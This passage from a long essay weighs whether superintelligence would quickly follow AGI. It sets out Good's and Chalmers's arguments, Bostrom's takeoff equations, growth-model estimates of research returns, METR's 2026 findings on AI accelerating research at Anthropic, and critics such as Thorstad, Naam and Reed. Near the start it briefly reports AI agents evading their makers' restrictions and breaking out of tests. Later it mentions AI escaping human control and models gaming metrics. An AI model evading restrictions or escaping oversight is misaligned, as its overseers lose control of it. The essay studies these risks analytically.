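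Believing that AGI is near can also be dangerous. Fisher and Severini argue that it creates pressure to compete for the advantage of being first. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence may rush its own companies and accept less testing. Warnings about superintelligence could therefore speed up its development, especially if people present its arrival as inevitable.

Ng's strongest objection was that nobody knew how to work productively on the problem. That was plausible in 2015, when machines could label photographs but could not carry out plans. In 2026, researchers can study systems that carry out plans and sometimes evade their makers' restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their tests. Solutions that work on these systems may fail on a superintelligence, but researchers can now test their ideas on real systems, however far away AGI may be.

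## Good, Chalmers and Thorstad: would superintelligence follow quickly?

Ng and Etzioni were mainly concerned with how long general AI would take to arrive, but the worry about superintelligence also depends on what would happen next. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design machines would far surpass human intelligence, and later writers modelled his argument mathematically. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow.

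### Good's argument and the premise Chalmers added

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

That conclusion needs more than a series of better machines. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, the second designs one that is 9% better, the third 8.1%, and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but none is even 2.7 times as good as the first.

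Chalmers filled this gap in 2010 with what he called the proportionality thesis, that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it gets proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If every machine can improve on itself by 10%, then 73 rounds produce a machine 1,000 times as good as the first. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation creates a more intelligent one.

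Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was thin. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and suggested that a fairly small difference in ability explained why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would stay proportional over many rounds. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but the example still wouldn't support it, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

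Chalmers also allowed for "defeaters", which stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. A disaster could destroy the laboratories, people or machines might not want to continue, or a government might ban the work. Diminishing returns are a different kind of obstacle because they would make the proportionality thesis false even if everybody kept trying.

### Bostrom's ratio

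In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If machines do the designing, optimisation power should grow with their intelligence, I. When recalcitrance is constant, this gives

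dI/dt = kI,

which is exponential growth and can be slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

Bostrom got an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that improvement becomes easier as the machine becomes more intelligent. The equation is then

dI/dt = kI²,

and its solution reaches infinity at a definite date. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. A model of this kind can still describe part of the process well before some limit takes over.

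Bostrom based the assumption of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He asked readers to suppose that, with software included, computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since economists estimate that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This decisively undermines Bostrom's evidence, and newer models don't assume that improvement gets easier.

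### A growth model with diminishing returns

In the newer models, ideas can become harder to find, but a growing workforce of AI researchers might make up for it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) summarise the balance between these two effects with a number, r. Each time the total research ever done on AI software doubles, the software's ability doubles r times, so research improves the software more when r is higher.

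Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that research effort grows in proportion to software ability. The time that each doubling of ability takes then follows in three steps:

1. To double ability, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
2. Ability has doubled since the previous round, so the AI workforce does research twice as fast.
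3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows. Ten doublings multiply ability by about 1,000.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 38 months |
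| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 6, 6.9, 8 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24 | about 510 years |

With r = 2, an endless series of doublings would take about 20 months in total. With r = 1 the pace stays constant, and below 1 it slows down. But values just above and just below 1 have similar results at first, so a lot can happen before it becomes clear whether r for AI research is above or below 1.

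"Ability" here usually means efficiency, which is easier to measure than intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Ord points out that this is therefore a model of a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent.

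### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research labour grew about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency a year for 1.24 doublings of labour, so r is 1.33/1.24, or about 1.07.

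He compares this with estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
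| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The data also have serious weaknesses, some of which Chan and colleagues describe. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forum post on Davidson and Houlden's work, complained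 that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI labs.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after AI takes over all AI research. If r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But their calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it makes progress less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The estimate of a year and a half is therefore even less certain than r.

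Tadepalli doubts that a single number can describe the process. A model that counts only the total amount of research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same number of AI workers has to cover more tasks.

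He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Because that figure depends on the ranges he chose, he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest progress in efficiency and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help settle the question more than better measurements of any other input in his model.

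### Too little computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's growth model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but it leaves out the computing power they need to test their ideas. Suppose a company can afford the equivalent of ten full-size training runs a year, and that an experiment is useful only if it is at least 1% as large as a full run. The company can then do at most 1,000 useful experiments a year, whether it has 10,000 AI researchers or ten million.

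More efficient software reduces the compute needed for a given kind of experiment, but it also lets the company train a more advanced model on the same chips. If experiments have to keep pace with the most advanced models, the company still can't run more of them.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Write K for computing power and L for research labour, and suppose that

research output = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3).

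If K is fixed, the company needs eight times as many researchers to double its output. This cuts the effective value of r to a third, so an r of 1.26 would become 0.42. Progress would then slow down rather than speed up, with each doubling of ability taking about 2.6 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took six months, the next two would take about 16 and 41 months.

Nobody knows whether research labour and computing power combine in this way. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily one can replace the other. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from not at all to quite easily. Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's work that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. However, researchers can already predict some results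 of large runs from very small ones, and AI researchers might become much better at this. They could also find improvements that don't require experiments, such as faster code. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the matter, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring their progress.

Training also takes time. The longest training runs now last three months or more, but in the example with r = 2 the fourth doubling takes only about two months. To keep that pace, developers would have to shorten the runs, improve models between runs, or get more than one doubling out of each run. Ord proves that ability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. But growth can still be faster than exponential even if every round takes three months, as long as the gains per round keep increasing. A minimum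 length for training runs therefore rules out the most extreme version of the model, but not a takeoff over a few years.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI systems doing research would be fishing in the same pond as humans, so Thorstad expects them to have the same difficulty.

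Thorstad is almost certainly right that ideas will get harder to find, but the growth model already accounts for this. Moore's law, his main example, shows why diminishing returns may not be enough to prevent acceleration. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, a ratio of about five, far above 1. If the chips had been doing the research, and their research ability had grown in proportion to their transistor count, progress would have sped up enormously. This comparison exaggerates what AI researchers could do alone, since the chip industry also spent heavily on factories and equipment.

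Thorstad would also deny that better chips lead to proportionally better research. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power led to only linear improvements in performance.

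But whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in points, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every decade. Thorstad asked his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and researchers have since begun to use one, the time horizon. Tadepalli reports that it doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. It measures how much work an AI can do unaided, which may not be intelligence but matters more for research. However, more than half of the growth came from additional computing power, which an explosion driven by software couldn't rely on.

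Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks can stop an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to Kelly's example of waiting for experiments. But the limit of ten assumes that extra work on one part can never make up for a lack of work on another. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far it can, if a tenth of the tasks always required people, research would be limited to about 370 times what the human staff could do alone. If that tenth kept shrinking, the limit would keep rising. Thorstad is right that one persistent bottleneck can stop an explosion, but research could first increase tenfold or a hundredfold, which could still change a great deal.

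Thorstad's most general point is that rapid growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that AI will also run into physical limits, such as energy shortages and the size of atoms, and that anyone who predicts sustained explosive growth needs very strong evidence.

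This is a good reason not to extend a curve to infinity, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1. But superintelligence requires growth to continue only until machines are far beyond people, and Thorstad's argument doesn't show that the limits come before that point. The evidence he asks for also depends on how extreme the prediction is. He is arguing against growth over several orders of magnitude, until machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a weaker version of the hypothesis, arguing that it is nearly as worrying and much easier to support. A takeoff that lasted three years and ended with machines far better than any expert would be slow compared with Bostrom's example, but people would still have very little time to react.

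### A different step of the chain

Thorstad notes that critics usually attack the idea of general intelligence or deny that machines will reach the human level soon. He names Lucas, Dreyfus, and Landgrebe and Smith among those who take the second approach. He calls the critics' concerns "well taken" but sets them aside and argues on different grounds. His objections would therefore be just as strong if someone built an AGI tomorrow, whereas theirs would have failed.

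His objections therefore lower the chance that superintelligence soon follows AGI, the second factor in the chain, which the no-path argument can't do. Thorstad also explains that if AI improved slowly, a single AI would be less likely to gain control of the world, because its rivals would have time to catch up and people would have time to respond. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to explain how a less powerful machine could cause one. And if the danger is far off, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. These points make the danger less urgent, though several AIs that became powerful over 20 years could still escape human control.

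Someone can doubt both that AGI will arrive this century and that an explosion would follow if it did. But each doubt needs its own evidence, since an estimate of r doesn't show whether machines can understand a joke.

### What the feedback loop requires

Good started from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of those activities, the design of machines. The growth model leaves out the others too. Its AI workers have to write code, choose experiments and interpret the results, but they don't have to comfort a patient, clear a dinner table or write a good novel.

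Machines may not need to do all of AI research to cause an intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, and an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. A human ability that machines never match would prevent an explosion only if AI research depended on it. Judging which ideas are worth testing might be such an ability, but recognising sarcasm probably isn't.

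However, a loop that runs on AI research would not automatically produce superintelligence, which must be far ahead of people in virtually every domain. AI researchers can test a change to a training program and see the result quickly. To improve a machine's grasp of biology, they may need experiments on living cells, which are slower and more expensive. An intelligence explosion might therefore first produce a machine far better than people at software and mathematics but not at medicine or politics. Its makers could then use it to look for ways of learning those subjects from less data. Whether it became a superintelligence would depend on how well that worked.

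## Evidence from 2026 on whether AI is speeding up AI research

Growth models treat AI systems as research workers, but for most of 2026 the public could only guess how much research these systems were doing. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference.

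### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time researchers working inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

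METR measured the pace of progress by comparing how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare a new model with an old one that was tested on easier benchmarks.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
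| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, 1.9 times the old pace. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It offers two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

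Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in progress, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no other change of pace. When unreleased internal models are included, progress appears to have sped up more generally. People outside the companies may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it begins.

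All these figures measure performance on well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how closely this performance tracks broader ability, and many of the benchmarks are becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

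If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They point out that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, for example, research output rises with the cube root of labour when computing power is fixed, so raising output 1.7-fold would take about five times as much labour (1.7³).

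The 80% figure is the least certain of METR's main estimates, because nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical company that has no AI. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration so far comes from people working with AI, so it doesn't show how fast research would progress without them.

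Outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't verify that. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

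METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Anthropic's earlier evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

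Surveys are a weak guide partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but the tools have improved a lot since. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a newer experiment couldn't provide a reliable update because many programmers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI. These programmers were probably among the people AI helped most, so leaving them out would make AI look less useful than it was.

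The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In one standard economic formula, if coding has a weight of one-third in research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If half the new code adds nothing useful, output is multiplied by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

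In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup from AI was large but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic, in a private version of its report, put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The factor of two matters because it is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold of "dramatic" acceleration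 (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

### Time horizons

METR also measures progress across many companies' public models with the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. A curve of the following kind describes the pattern:

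P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the success rate reaches 80% only on tasks that take people about 7 hours or less, and 95% only on tasks that take about 1.4 hours or less.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, it would pass a working month of 167 hours around September 2027.

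A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and a model may finish them much sooner. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person three or four days, because the tasks have clear goals, while much office work depends on knowing colleagues, customers and past decisions. Automatic scoring also misses some faults. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of recent AI solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

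The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to do them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty about the human times. A plausible systematic error could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort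 the trend.

Faster doubling is not by itself evidence that AI is improving AI. Horizons doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Models could do little research on their own when the faster pace began. Developers were also spending more and had begun to train models with reinforcement learning, which could have contributed to the speedup. METR's investigation at Anthropic is better evidence of feedback because METR tried to separate these causes.

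The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness could slow recursive self-improvement. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

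### Naam's case against a runaway

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, agrees that AI already helps to improve AI. But in September he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His case has eight main points:

1. AI is already superintelligent in some narrow fields.
2. Real AI research is harder than benchmarks and forecasts suggest.
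3. Impressive figures about AI's work translate into much smaller gains in progress.
4. Progress shows no sign of running away.
5. Keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources.
6. Better AI may be necessary just to maintain that pace.
7. Each advance is harder than the last, because ideas get harder to find.
8. The current loop is too weak to sustain itself, which he also infers from OpenAI's data.

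A weak loop can still produce some extra progress. Suppose each improvement leads to a further improvement one-fifth as large. The total is then

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25.

Naam's estimate suggests that the loop adds something like 25% and then dies out. Most estimates of r in the growth model, however, are near or above the level at which progress would speed up, though they assume that AI does all the research. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that researchers need better data.

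METR's report appeared six weeks after Naam's essay and weakens the fourth point. Naam also wrote in his list of contents that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR found a substantial one at Anthropic. An acceleration isn't necessarily a runaway, though, and one year of faster progress is consistent with either a one-time increase or continued growth. If AI raised the pace to 1.9 times the old rate and it stayed there, the next three years would bring 5.7 years of progress at the old pace. If the pace kept growing 1.9-fold every year, they would bring about 23 years of progress.

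The evidence supports his third point better. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, but METR estimates that the company's overall progress only about doubled. His fifth point is also consistent with METR's finding that training compute had not grown faster than before. Compute could still have been growing at its earlier rate, so even the old pace of progress may have required ever larger computers.

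Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same report. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In August, even the group member with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their forecasting model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November at less than 4%, and they haven't settled why it was wrong. This error is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but not to rely heavily on dates from a revised version of the same model.

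Noah Smith, whose blog published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects fairly soon even without an intelligence explosion. The speed of progress still matters a great deal to the worry about superintelligence, because slower progress would give people more time to test each generation of machines before building the next.

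### Patel's answers to objections

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel largely agrees about today's systems. He says they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

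He thinks AI research is different because, like mathematics, it has many measures of success that a computer can check. Machines could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most jobs. He expects such machines to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, and to produce more general systems that would soon surpass people at everything.

Cindy Wu, another critic, objects that choosing the measure is most of the work. A badly chosen measure lets a model get a high score without gaining the ability that researchers want. Patel gives several examples of measures that he thinks would be hard to cheat:

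- how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training
- how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- how quickly a model trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity

These would measure quite different abilities, and a system that improved on all of them would probably be learning something general. But none measures whether a model can run a hospital or judge a political opponent's intentions. A model might also predict text about a job without being able to do the job well.

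Patel also replies that new learning methods tend to work beyond the tasks they were first used for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for generating images. Developers first used reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful elsewhere. He therefore expects a method that improves results on one measure to improve them on many others.

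Training data could still be a bottleneck. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, improved more because of better data than because of better designs. Most of the gains from data came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. An automated researcher could do that work too. However, the comparison shows only that better use of text made models better at predicting text, not that filtering can supply experience nobody has recorded.

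### Reed's Goodhart Singularity

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) centres on that gap in the data. Reed grants that AI may take over AI research completely, but denies that superintelligence in every domain would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law because he expects an isolated AI that improves itself against benchmarks to appear to approach superintelligence while mainly getting better at benchmarks.

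His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can get good at most tasks without practice, and this includes AI.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example won't help when there are no relevant examples.
4. Simulations won't fill the gap, because an AI can't tell whether a simulation is realistic if it doesn't yet understand the task.
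5. The missing data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no full record of how somebody did the work. Programming is an exception because the code that people leave behind is the work itself. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how millions of customers will respond to a new product, because many haven't decided and will respond partly to one another.

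This form of the all-domains argument is most relevant to a fast takeoff. Reed starts from fully automated AI research, which is supposed to drive the takeoff, and asks whether it can quickly produce ability in other domains. If each domain needs its own slow experience, then when superintelligence arrives depends on how fast machines can collect that experience, even if AI software improves very rapidly.

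METR's judgement tasks support Reed, as does its finding that maintainers would reject many solutions that pass automatic tests. In both cases, models do better when a computer can score the answer. The programming results are especially strong evidence because he thinks AI companies have their best data in that field.

The first step of Reed's argument is the least secure. He expects that developers will need a diverse set of real problems to create a learning method as good as a person's, and he points out that evolution had one. But evolution's problems did not include law or nuclear physics, which people now learn, so a learning method can work far beyond the problems that shaped it. The success of recent models on ARC's unfamiliar games is also evidence that models don't strictly need to practise every task in advance, though games give much quicker feedback than most jobs.

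If AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, machines would still need real experience, but perhaps not much. A new employee often becomes useful within a few months. If 10,000 copies of an AI each spent a month in a different workplace, and their developer could combine what they learned, they would gain more than 800 years of experience in that month. Reed's fifth step might then delay superintelligence by months or a few years, which is compatible with a fast takeoff.

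Running more copies of a machine can't speed up every kind of feedback. A drug trial that follows patients for four years takes four years, however many machines study the results, and testing a political strategy may require an election. Lasting gaps in machine ability are therefore most likely in fields with slow feedback. But a machine can test an attempt at hacking within seconds and an attempt at persuasion within a conversation, so it could become dangerous in those ways before it was any good at running a country.

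Reed doesn't think his argument proves that superintelligence is impossible, and he expects the world to change enormously within 50 years. He thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do with models internally and too little to who controls data from real work. If he is right, hospitals, factories and armies that hold such data could influence how quickly AI becomes capable in their fields. Shifting attention this way is risky if automated research produces systems that learn efficiently, because the most important step would then happen inside the companies.

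### Institutions and the pace of change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect rapid improvement without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

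Institutions do slow many uses of technology. A hospital has to train staff, protect patients' records and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it lets an AI choose treatments. If Reed is right about practice, such delays would also slow AI's progress in medicine, because it would have fewer chances to learn.

AI companies have fewer such obstacles. They can give a new model to their own researchers as soon as it works, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore offers less protection against rapid progress in AI research than against sudden changes in medicine or law. It may still limit the harm an AI could do, since a machine without access to a power grid would first have to gain it. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would be useful whether or not a takeoff occurs.

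The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of change from its speed and scale. People who expect superintelligence soon make three predictions: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, far more capable systems will quickly follow, and they will rapidly transform the world. Williams is sympathetic to scepticism about all three, because the claim that the world will change faster than ever before needs extraordinary evidence. But he finds no decisive argument against the predictions, and thinks the best objections show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and less powerful than enthusiasts expect.

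Naam and Reed fit this description, since neither denies that AI will become much more capable. Landgrebe and Smith don't, because they deny that machines can ever have general intelligence. Williams excludes views like theirs from what he calls responsible scepticism, which doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce.
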